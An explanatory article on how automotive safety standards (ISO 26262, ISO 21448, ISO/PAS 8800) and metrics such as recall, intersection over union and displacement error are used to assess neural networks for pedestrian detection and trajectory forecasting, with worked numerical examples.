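# Bias, Prediction Error, Robustness and Generalisation in the Safety Assessment of Vehicle AI

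## How neural networks are used in vehicles and which safety standards apply

Many modern cars contain neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These networks find pedestrians and vehicles in camera images, read road signs, forecast where other road users will be in a few seconds, and in some electric cars estimate the charge left in the battery. A network can cause a crash even when no part is broken and the code has no mistakes, because what it learned is wrong for the scene in front of the camera. Automotive safety engineers therefore examine the trained network itself for prediction error, unpredictability, robustness, generalisation and bias.

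All of these properties relate to a stated set of conditions, the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a driving function has to work. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hands-off driving that works only on divided highways with clear lane markings and at moderate speeds. Poor detection in snow may be acceptable in a feature whose ODD excludes snow, if the car reliably recognises snow and hands control back to the driver.

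### From camera image to brakes

Hawkins (2025) describes a processing chain for road signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI. Much the same stages apply when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a car.

The chain begins with pre-processing, which evens out the light in the raw image, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. This stage may also reject the image, for instance if it is too dark or the camera has dead pixels, and the vehicle can then fall back to a safe state. Next, the neural network outputs a bounding box (a rectangle with four coordinates) and a label such as "pedestrian" for each object it detects, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

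These results go into an object database along with data from other channels, such as radar. The database tracks each object from frame to frame and holds an estimate of its position and path. A forecasting step extends the path a few seconds ahead, sometimes using a second network that estimates whether a pedestrian is about to cross. A decision component then selects an action, such as braking, and control electronics carry it out.

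The camera captures many frames of the same pedestrian, so the decision component has several chances to respond. Missing the pedestrian in one frame need not matter, but missing them in ten consecutive frames may. Hawkins notes that the database can omit a real object, include one that does not exist, or record one in the wrong place, and that any of these errors may create a hazard. For example, a car that stops for a nonexistent stop sign risks being hit from behind.

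This problem also arises in networks that don't process images. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) studied a network that estimates a battery's state of charge, the percentage of capacity remaining. Conventional methods count the charge that flows in and out, or infer the level from the battery's voltage at rest. A network can model the battery's nonlinear behaviour better, but if it reports too little charge, which can happen even when every sensor works correctly, the battery may overcharge and overheat. The worst result is gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment.

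### Data in place of a specification

In conventional software, a programmer turns a written requirement into code, and testers check the code against the requirement. For a neural network, developers collect images, people draw boxes on them and label the contents, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that nobody can write down the right output for every possible input, except in trivial tasks. The requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road", for example, leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the network must find one, and how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate. In practice, the labelled images determine much of this. If they include no wheelchair users, the network has not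 learned to recognise wheelchair users reliably as pedestrians.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes learned functions as "less specification-driven" than other software. It also warns that adding examples of familiar situations biases a model towards them and away from rarer situations that also occur on real roads, so a larger dataset can make the model perform worse in dangerous cases. Reviewers cannot rely on reading the program instead, because a neural network's parameters are often too complex for anyone to understand and verify.

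Developers usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, compare candidate networks on the validation set, and use the test set only at the end. They separate the sets because a network can score well on the images it was trained on by fitting their accidental details (overfitting), and because repeatedly choosing between networks on the validation set gradually fits the chosen network to that set too. Hawkins calls the three sets development data, internal test data and verification data, and specifies that people who took no part in the development create the verification data.

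The standards for vehicle AI use the word "validation" in two senses, which can confuse readers. In safety engineering, it means confirming that the system meets its safety requirements once it is part of the vehicle.

### Counting detection errors

A false negative is a real object that the network misses, and a false positive is a reported object that is not there. Recall is the share of real objects that the network finds, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real.

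Engineers decide whether a reported box matches the true box by computing their intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the reported one is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. Engineers commonly count anything above 0.5 as a match.

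Now suppose that a small test set contains four stop signs and that a detector reports five boxes. The table ranks them by confidence.

| Box | Confidence | Matches a real stop sign? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | No, an advertising board | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
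| 5 | 0.40 | No, a tree | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

With all five boxes, the detector has two false positives and one false negative, giving a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75. If the developers discard every box with a confidence below 0.85, precision rises to 1.00 and recall falls to 0.50. Both results come from the same detector, so precision and recall are hard to interpret without the threshold.

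Average precision does not depend on a single threshold. It is the sum of the precision values at each row where the detector finds a new sign (1.00, 1.00 and 0.75), with zero for the sign it never finds, divided by the number of real signs. Here that gives 2.75/4, or 0.69. Mean average precision is the average of this figure over all object classes. If the same detector scores 0.91 on speed-limit signs, its mean average precision over the two classes is 0.80, which can look good even though the detector missed one stop sign in four.

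### What each standard covers

ISO 26262, now in its 2018 edition, is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It deals with functional safety, meaning protection against harm caused by malfunctions in these systems. A malfunction may come from a random hardware fault, such as a failed memory cell, or a systematic error, such as a mistake in the code.

Engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the possible injuries (S0 to S3), how likely the vehicle is to be in the relevant situation (exposure, E1 to E4) and how easily the driver or others could avert the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with stricter development requirements at higher levels. Only the worst rating on all three scales gives D. Lower-risk combinations receive the label QM (quality management)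 instead of a level, which means ISO 26262 imposes no special safety requirements on the component.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, a subject engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. Its central idea is the functional insufficiency, which is a limit in what the system can do or a gap in its specification. A triggering condition, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, exposes the insufficiency. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

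Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm constructed a hypothetical case in which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 lead to different conclusions. A hands-off driving feature may operate only on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and makes the feature available. The driver accepts it and lets go of the wheel, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Under ISO 26262, they rated the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives a QM rating, partly because the driver remains responsible for supervising the car. Under ISO 21448, they gave the same severity and controllability ratings, and because both are above zero, that standard requires a further assessment of the remaining risk. They assumed that this risk was too high without measuring it, but the example still shows that a QM rating does not rule out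 the need for further safety analysis.

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), which applies to AI in safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary form of standard, and Serbia's standards institute already lists it as due for revision (ISS, 2024). ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems, and extends the concepts of ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies.

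The documents that apply depend on the function. A pedestrian detector needs ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. Skoglund and colleagues consider ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for their battery estimator, because ISO 21448 is meant for functions that rely on complex sensors to interpret the surroundings. ISO gives a similar example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

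Different standards can also apply to parts of the same AI system. According to Skoglund and colleagues, the trained network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while a conventional pre-processing component falls under ISO 26262 even when it is part of the AI system. In the camera chain above, ISO 26262 would therefore apply to an ordinary noise filter and ISO/PAS 8800 to the detector that follows it.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which is not specific to cars, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods reduced the risk sufficiently when the report came out. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, but the deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III. The report also grades how a system uses AI, from making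 decisions inside a safety function down to having no influence on one. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's general framework to road vehicles without explicitly using its classes.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no minimum recall for pedestrian detectors. In the introduction, ISO explains that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. The document instead gives principles for a project-specific assurance argument, a structured case that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. The manufacturer chooses the metrics and thresholds and has to justify them. An assessor, a person or body independent of the developers, judges whether the justification holds.

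Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, an overview by a firm that sells tool qualification, describes the recommendations as less concrete than those of traditional software standards, which name specific test methods. The requirements that Hawkins reproduces largely support this, since several call for "a justification" or "sufficient measures" and leave the project to decide what these should contain.

The specification also starts after hazard analysis, which is outside its scope. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that someone has already broken down the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that no such breakdown exists for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under limited conditions with a human ready to take over. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes the same precondition. If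 the objection is right, a manufacturer could follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still aim for the wrong error rate. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles.

ISO sells the full text of the specification for 227 Swiss francs and gives away only the contents, foreword and introduction, which makes it harder to establish which properties of a network the specification covers. The contents list an Annex D, about two pages long, with "detailed considerations on safety-related properties of AI systems". The introduction says these properties are a subset of those in ISO/IEC 22989, a general standard of AI terminology, and refers readers to separate technical reports on bias (ISO/IEC TR 24027) and on the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1).

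Public accounts of the specification's properties differ, and none of them claims to reproduce the annex:

- Validas names bias, prediction accuracy, robustness and generalisation.
- Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), by an engineer at the toolmaker Synopsys, names generalisation, robustness and explainability, followed by "etc."
- Abbaspour and colleagues derive their example requirements from robustness, reliability, and bias and fairness, which they call core AI safety properties.

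Robustness is the only property in all three accounts. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) also lists generalisation among the limitations that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses. *「ISO/PAS 8800 道路車輛－安全與人工智慧」簡介* (陳, 2025), a summary by a Taiwanese legal researcher, counts unpredictability among the risks of vehicle AI and explains it as failure in rare situations that developers could not fully foresee. The five properties examined here are therefore a reasonable working set, but they are not ISO's official list.

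### From a gap in the data to a hazard

Burton adapted a model from conventional dependability engineering to show how a flaw in training becomes a danger on the road. The following example applies the model to a pedestrian in low sun.

1. The training images contain very few pedestrians with the sun low behind them. This is the cause.
2. The network does not learn to recognise a dark outline against glare as a person. This is the insufficiency, and it may stay hidden for months.
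3. One evening the car meets a pedestrian in exactly that light, which is the triggering condition.
4. The network outputs no box, a false negative.
5. No later stage makes up for the error. The radar return is too weak, say, and the database holds no earlier track of the person. The AI system as a whole has now failed.
6. The car keeps its speed towards the pedestrian, and that is the hazard.

Harm occurs only if every link in the chain holds, so engineers can try to break it at any point. They can collect more low-sun images before training, compare the camera's output with radar during driving, or restrict the ODD. The same model applies to other faults. In Burton's examples, accidental correlations in the training data lead to false positives, which plausibility checks may catch, and poorly adjusted confidence values lead to wrong classifications.

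A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a chain is hard to find by testing. Suppose that one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 involves a low sun, that the network misses 20% of those pedestrians, and that radar detects 90% of the ones the network misses. Both the network and radar then miss the pedestrian in 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 of all encounters, or 2 in 100,000. Over a fleet of cars, that could mean many people. The low-sun misses lower the network's overall recall by only 0.02 percentage points, too little to notice in an ordinary test report. The calculation assumes that radar works as well in the triggering condition as at other times. This is plausible for low sun but much less so for heavy rain, which can degrade several sensors at once.

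Burton's model is a way to organise an analysis and contains no data on how often each link occurs. Burton states that anyone who measures a property of a network must also argue that the property is connected to dangerous failures. ISO/PAS 8800 includes its own causal model of the sources of functional insufficiencies and uses it to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. Those requirements can take the form of a safety contract, a statement that the output meets certain guarantees whenever the input meets certain assumptions.

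The five properties belong at different points on the chain.

| Property | Meaning | Place on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A systematic difference in error between groups of people, objects or conditions | Often begins at the cause, where one group has too few or too poor examples |
| Generalisation | The ability to perform on new inputs as well as on the data used for training and testing | The insufficiency, when what the network learned does not carry over to the road |
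| Robustness | The ability to keep performance when the input is degraded or altered | Between triggering condition and output: how much glare, rain or noise it takes to cause an error |
| Unpredictability | The difficulty of telling in advance which inputs will produce a wrong output | The same link, when the triggering condition is one that nobody has identified |
| Prediction error | The difference between the network's output and the truth | The wrong output itself |

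The categories overlap. An engineer could describe the low-sun failure as poor generalisation, because the training data lacked such scenes, or as poor robustness, because glare degraded the image. If the network missed children in that light more often than adults, the failure would also show bias. Each label leads to a different test. Engineers can test generalisation with fresh data from the road, robustness by degrading existing images in a controlled way, and bias by comparing results between groups.

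## Turning a safety goal into a claim that can be tested

Before engineers can test a pedestrian detector, they need a rule for judging whether an output is good enough. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague for this. Burton rewrites it as a criterion: the system must correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, with a true positive rate and position errors "sufficient to avoid collisions". Engineers then have to choose the range, N, the rate and the permitted errors for a particular car.

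*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives one set of choices. SMIRK, a research demonstrator of emergency braking for pedestrians, runs only in a simulator. A radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network classifies the object as a pedestrian or not from the camera image. The accuracy requirements below apply once the radar indicates a collision in less than four seconds.

| Question | Requirement in SMIRK |
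|---|---|
| Who counts as a pedestrian? | Anyone upright, whatever their size or appearance, but not people sitting or lying on the road |
| At what distance? | 93% accuracy within 80 m, and at most 7% false negatives within 50 m |
| How much of the body may be hidden? | No figure, but the data must include partly hidden pedestrians |
| How large may the position error be? | 50 cm |
| How many misses are tolerable? | In 99% of sequences of five images, at most one miss |
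| How many false alarms are tolerable? | False positives per image of at most 0.1% within 80 m |

The camera delivers ten images a second, so five images cover half a second. A car at 70 km/h, the highest speed in SMIRK's ODD, travels almost 10 metres in that time.

A network can satisfy the limit on average misses and still break the limit for sequences. Suppose it misses 7% of pedestrians in each image, with each miss independent of the others. Two or more misses then occur in about 4% of five-image sequences, four times as many as the requirement allows. To comply, the network could miss no more than about 3.3% of pedestrians per image. Real misses also tend to cluster, because consecutive images show the same person in the same light. Burton notes that later processing filters out scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones.

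*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives a general form of the sequence rule for a sign detector. If the system needs at least x detections in n images to confirm an object, n − x + 1 misses make it fail. With SMIRK's rule of four detections in five images, two misses cause a failure.

Ideally, the physics of the situation determines the tolerable number of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The object tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The detector can therefore miss the vehicle at most 13 times in a row without causing a crash.

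Deciding who counts as a pedestrian is harder because calculation can't settle it. SMIRK's simulator offers adult men and women, boys and male road workers, but no girls, so tests there provide little evidence that the system meets the requirement to recognise people whatever their appearance. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) treats any definition of a pedestrian as partly qualitative and proposes requiring the network to detect all obstacles, human or not. This would probably make the vehicle brake more often for harmless objects.

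### The safety contract

Burton writes the finished requirement as a safety contract:

For every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

- I is the set of all possible inputs, and i is one of them, such as a camera image.
- A(i) is true if the input meets the assumptions, for example daylight, a clean lens and an upright pedestrian within 50 m.
- M is the machine-learning system, meaning the trained network and the processing that follows it, and M(i) is its output for the input i.
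- G(i, M(i)) is true if the output meets the guarantees, for example a detection within 50 cm of the pedestrian's true position.
- The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well".

An input that violates the assumptions cannot break the contract, so developers can make a contract easier to fulfil by narrowing its assumptions. Burton therefore requires a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid during driving.

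Each safety goal may need its own guarantees. SMIRK's developers considered both missed pedestrians and "ghost braking", when the car brakes hard for no reason. They judged that a driver can often still brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract ghost braking. They therefore wrote one requirement that the system detect pedestrians and another that it reject inputs that do not resemble the training data.

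Nobody can check the contract for every possible image, and no realistic detector would fulfil it every time. Burton therefore replaces "for every input" with a probability:

(sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G are true) / (sum of P(i) over inputs where A is true) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the ODD, and these probabilities add up to 1. The fraction is the probability that the system meets its guarantees, given that the assumptions hold. AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable value of that probability. An AC of 0.995 allows up to five failures in every 1,000 inputs.

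P(i) is difficult to determine because engineers would need to know how often every combination of person, clothing, posture, light, weather and background occurs, including triggering conditions that nobody has yet identified. These frequencies also change as fashions, vehicles and roads change. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* adds that automated cars may alter how often dangerous situations arise.

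Engineers can instead count failures in a sample of inputs. The measured failure rate is

λ = (number of sampled inputs where A is true and G is false) / (number of sampled inputs where A is true)

and the test succeeds if 1 − λ ≥ AC. This formula gives every sampled input the same weight, so the result depends on what the sample contains.

Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary light and 10% of those in low sun. On a test set of 9,900 images in ordinary light and 100 in low sun, it fails about 20 times, which gives a λ of 0.2% and satisfies an AC of 0.995. If 5% of encounters on the road are in low sun, the failure rate there is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. This violates the criterion, even though every count in the test was correct.

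### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

In ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion describes the level of risk that is tolerable and does not depend on any test method. A validation target is a value that a test must reach to support the claim that the criterion is met. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace how engineers get from one to the other. They start from the principles that the standard lists for deciding what is tolerable:

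- "As low as reasonably practicable" asks whether further risk reduction is feasible.
- Minimal endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.
- A positive risk balance requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes.
- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", uses an existing system as the benchmark.

The standard gives the example of a car whose automatic emergency braking reacts to an object that is not there, so that the car behind may run into it. The criterion is that such unintended braking must not happen more often than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Engineers divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of these collisions. With invented figures of 700 billion kilometres and 350,000 collisions, the result is one collision per 2 million kilometres. A safety factor of two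 would then permit one unintended braking event per 4 million kilometres. The validation target is the distance that test cars must drive to support this claim, and this distance depends on the statistics of rare events.

Betschinske and colleagues point out that the benchmark is too strict in one respect, because many unintended braking events cause no collision. It is also too lenient, because the comparison overstates the benefit of emergency braking, which cannot prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause.

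Burton gives validation targets the general form E(S, M) ≥ VT, where S is a sample of inputs that meet the assumptions and M is the system. E is the measure the test calculates from S and M, such as recall, and VT is the value E has to reach. One acceptance criterion may need several such targets.

### Four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for a machine-learning system into four categories.

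Engineers measure the failure rate by running the system on a sample and counting how often it breaks its guarantees. Burton wants the sample to be both representative and able to expose failures. These aims conflict, because a test set with many scenes of low sun and half-hidden children reveals more failures but no longer reflects how often such scenes occur on the road. Engineers then have to reweight the results or keep separate test sets. A lower tolerable failure rate also requires a more precise estimate.

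**Tests of specific insufficiencies** include searching for triggering conditions, degrading images to measure robustness, and checking whether errors are scattered or consecutive. Engineers may also inspect the network's internal activity, for example with a heat map of the image areas that influenced an output. Burton cautions that this inspection may not measure anything that leads directly to a dangerous failure, although it can strengthen other evidence.

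**Measures during operation.** The network can output an uncertainty estimate, a plausibility check can reject the detection of a pedestrian who appears to move impossibly fast, and radar can detect someone the camera missed. The car can also slow down in bad weather, which makes some errors less harmful. The evidence for each measure is its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous errors it catches.

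During design, developers can choose a different type of network, set criteria for the training data or restrict the ODD. They then have to repeat the failure-rate measurements and the targeted tests to find out whether the change helped, because the change does not itself show that the system is safe.

The work is iterative, and Burton expects that for many applications it will not produce a convincing argument until developers reduce what they require of the system.

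Burton also applies the scheme to a pedestrian detector in a table that links errors to causes, countermeasures and metrics. The following example fills in the table's row on false negatives for the case of wheelchair users.

| Step | Entry in Burton's table | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Under-specification and a lack of scalable oversight | Nobody stated that wheelchair users count as pedestrians, and people could not check all the training data |
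| Insufficiency | Lack of generalisation | The network does not recognise a seated person with wheels as a pedestrian |
| Error | False negative | No box appears |
| Design measure | Balanced training set | Developers add images of wheelchair users |
| Metric for the design measure | Coverage of the ODD model | The share of listed combinations that the data include |
| Operation measure | Comparison with other sensor data | Radar reports an object where the camera network found nothing |
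| Metric for the operation measure | Diagnostic coverage | The share of such misses that the comparison catches |

An ODD model is a structured list of what the car may encounter. Suppose it lists four kinds of pedestrian, three lighting conditions and three distance bands, which makes 36 combinations. If the data lack wheelchair users at night at all three distances, coverage is 33/36, or 92%. But if the list omits wheelchair users, it has only 27 combinations and the same data cover all of them, so coverage rises to 100% even though the data still lack wheelchair users at night. Coverage is useful evidence only together with a review of the list.

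The table lists no measure during operation for incorrect classification, and none during design for false positives caused by distribution shift. Burton concludes that targets for different errors should depend on what the rest of the system can catch. If later checks remove most false positives, developers can accept more of them to miss fewer pedestrians.

### From test results to acceptable safety

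The argument connecting these tests to safety on the road has six premises, reconstructed below from Burton's formulas and *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*.

1. *The assumptions match the conditions in which the car will drive.* This is inductive, because engineers generalise from the roads they have observed.
2. *If the system meets its guarantees often enough, the risk from the whole vehicle is tolerable.* Engineers can calculate this, but the calculation uses estimated rates of traffic situations and injuries, so it is partly inductive.
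3. *The measured properties cover the ways in which the guarantees can fail.* A test of the network alone cannot show whether the car avoids a collision. It measures recall or robustness instead, and the link from these to collisions is an inductive judgement about causes.
4. *The test inputs represent the road and have correct labels.* Representativeness is inductive. People can recheck the labels, though usually only for a sample.
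5. *The system reached every validation target on those inputs.* This is not inductive, since anyone with the data and the network can repeat the calculation.
6. *The measures during operation catch the required share of the remaining errors.* This is inductive, because engineers measure the share on errors they have already found or created.

The conclusion is that the system will meet its guarantees on the road with a probability of at least AC. This does not follow with certainty, even if all six premises are true. Burton marks the final step with an arrow for inductive implication and calls it a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates.

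In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) describe a network that classifies pedestrians correctly in 99% of benchmark images. Even if other parts of the car can handle the remaining 1%, they say this figure may not be enough to support a safety argument. Its value as evidence depends on how well the network's confidence values match its real accuracy, on the quality of the data, and on whether the developers understood the task and the roads. In experiments that included traffic sign recognition, they found that single figures for common metrics tend to overestimate performance.

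An assessor who reads only the test report can establish that the system reached its targets, but not that the targets were appropriate. SMIRK's developers, for instance, took its 93% accuracy target from an example in published guidance on machine-learning assurance and confirmed by testing that it worked for SMIRK. They did not calculate it from a tolerable number of injuries.

### Dividing the vehicle's risk among its components

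Society tolerates a certain rate of injuries per hour or kilometre, while a detector's criterion is a probability per image or per encounter, so one has to be converted into the other. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a paper by Werling, Faller, Betz and Straub about BMW's first Level 3 system, objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes this step for granted. The paper says that ISO 21448 does call for such a breakdown at Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it.

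They see less of a problem at lower levels of automation, where the driver can correct most errors. A tolerable rate for a lane-keeping system might be one failure in 1,000 hours, which a manufacturer can demonstrate with ordinary road tests. At Level 3, the driver is no longer an immediate safeguard, and the tolerable failure rates are far too low to test directly.

Their remedy begins with a risk limit for the whole vehicle. In an example with simplified figures, human drivers cause 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The automated system has to do better. Engineers then list the hazardous scenarios and give each a share of the permitted risk, using the formula

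injury rate = scenario rate × probability of system failure × probability of collision × probability of injury

In one scenario, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. This happens once in 50 hours, every failure to react leads to a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the budget is one death per billion hours, the permitted probability of failure per encounter is 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1), or 5 × 10⁻⁷, which means the car may fail to react in at most one encounter out of 2 million.

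No single sensor is likely to achieve this, so the design has separate camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) channels and brakes if at least two request it. In a simpler example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. Adjusted for the small sample, the estimated probabilities of a miss are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers would need about 100 times as many encounters to support that figure by testing only the complete system.

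Independence is a strong assumption, and Werling and colleagues do not rely on it in the full method. Radar and lidar can both have trouble separating stationary objects, such as a stopped vehicle, from the background. Engineers therefore measure the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle, model how speed and other shared influences affect all three channels, and simulate the scenario many times with random values.

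In the blocked-lane example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the limit for the entire vehicle. A sensitivity analysis, which shows how strongly each variable affects the result, found that the car's own speed contributed most. The engineers then capped how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane, setting the cap to keep the total risk within the budget. The division of risk between scenarios is therefore provisional and can change with the design.

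The method gives component targets a traceable origin, which SMIRK's 93% lacks, but it still relies on the inductive premises. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that no known approach can guarantee a complete list of hazardous scenarios, and they warn that their numerical examples sacrifice realism for clarity. They report that the framework supported the regulatory approval of the BMW system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They also say that the cars on the road are performing as expected, but they publish no field figures with that statement, and the lead author works for BMW.

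ISO/PAS 8800 starts after hazard analysis, so dividing the vehicle's risk is arguably the task of vehicle-level standards, but that leaves open how to divide it. Two papers offer methods. *The missing link* (2021) provides a template that connects vehicle-level and component-level claims through patterns of dangerous perception errors, and the limit of 13 consecutive misses for the stopped car comes from an application of it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* derives its sign detector's target from a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure.

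In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, information also flows upwards. If the network cannot reach its target, its developers report the known weaknesses to the system integrator, who may add another sensor and relax the requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a similar loop for their hands-off driving feature. They start with component requirements, estimate the resulting risk in tests and compare it with a vehicle-level target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for instance by raising a confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. They give no test results for this loop, and their example is a Level 2 system with a supervising driver, so their work does little to answer the objection about Level 3.

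## Prediction error and the mistakes that matter for safety

A target for a component limits how often it may make a prediction error, which can be either a wrong description of the present scene or a wrong forecast. The term covers both because machine-learning engineers call every output of a network a prediction, including a box around a pedestrian in the current image. In driving, the word also means a forecast of where that pedestrian will be in the next few seconds.

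Engineers can check a description of an image against the image's labels, but they can check a forecast only against what the road user did next. Even a sensible forecast may be wrong, because a pedestrian waiting at the kerb can still decide to cross.

| Kind | Error | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Missed object | No box for a person on a crossing | The car does not brake |
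| Description | Nonexistent object | A box around a shadow | The car brakes hard and the vehicle behind hits it |
| Description | Wrong class | The label "pedestrian" for a cyclist | The forecast assumes walking speed |
| Description | Wrong position or size | A box 2 m beyond the real lorry | The car brakes too late |
| Description | Lost track | A person beside the car drops out of the object database | The car sets off |
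| Forecast | Wrong path | The forecast keeps a pedestrian on the pavement, but they step into the road | The car brakes too late |
| Forecast | Wrong timing | The forecast keeps a braking bus moving | The car runs into the bus |

An error in the description usually carries over into the forecast. If the database records a cyclist's speed as 1 m/s too high, a forecast that assumes the speed stays constant will put the cyclist 3 m too far ahead after three seconds. Engineers can find out which component caused an error by running the forecasting step twice, once with the true positions and speeds and once with the detector's actual output.

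### Displacement error

The usual measure for forecasts is the distance between the forecast position and the true one. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) defines average displacement error as the mean of this distance on the ground over a set period, and applies it to the car's own path over periods of up to 6.4 seconds. Final displacement error is the distance at the end of the period. If d₁ to d_T are the distances at time steps 1 to T, then

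average displacement error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

final displacement error = d_T

Suppose a pedestrian stands 1 m from the kerb and then walks straight towards the road at 1 m/s. One forecast has the pedestrian standing still. Another has them crossing diagonally, moving 1 m towards the road and 1 m along it every second.

| Time | True distance walked towards the road | Error if the forecast is "stands still" | Error if the forecast is "crosses diagonally" |
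|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| 3 s | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |

Both forecasts have an average displacement error of 2 m and a final displacement error of 3 m. The diagonal forecast puts a person in the car's lane, so the car brakes, while the other leaves the lane empty, so the car keeps its speed.

Many forecasting networks output several possible paths because a pedestrian, for example, may wait or cross. Benchmarks often score only the path closest to the truth, using measures called minADE and minFDE. A network could output five paths along the pavement and one into the road with a probability of 2%. If the pedestrian crosses, the network would still score almost perfectly, but a car that acts on the most probable path would not brake. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) warns that such geometric measures often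 fail to capture safety or interaction between road users. It reports collision rates and displacement separately for every half-second up to six seconds, which shows when a car's path starts to drift.

### Why benchmark averages mislead

Suppose one detector misses a pedestrian 15 m ahead and another misses a parked car 90 m away, but they otherwise perform identically. Each miss adds one false negative, so the two detectors have the same overall recall.

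The consequences differ because the car has much less time to respond to the pedestrian than to the parked car. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 7.7 m to stop. If the pedestrian is in its path, it has to start braking within 0.7 seconds, or sooner if the software and brakes add delays. A camera that takes ten images a second captures six more images in that time. Even if the parked car stood directly in the way, the moving car would have 7.4 seconds to start braking, enough for 74 images.

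Mean average precision also treats position errors uniformly. Suppose a lorry is 8 m long and its rear is 8 m ahead of the car. One detector places its box 1 m too close and another 1 m too far away. If the boxes are otherwise perfect, both have an intersection over union of 7/9, or 0.78, and both count as correct. But the box that is too far away leaves the rear metre of the lorry uncovered, so the car plans as if that metre of road were free.

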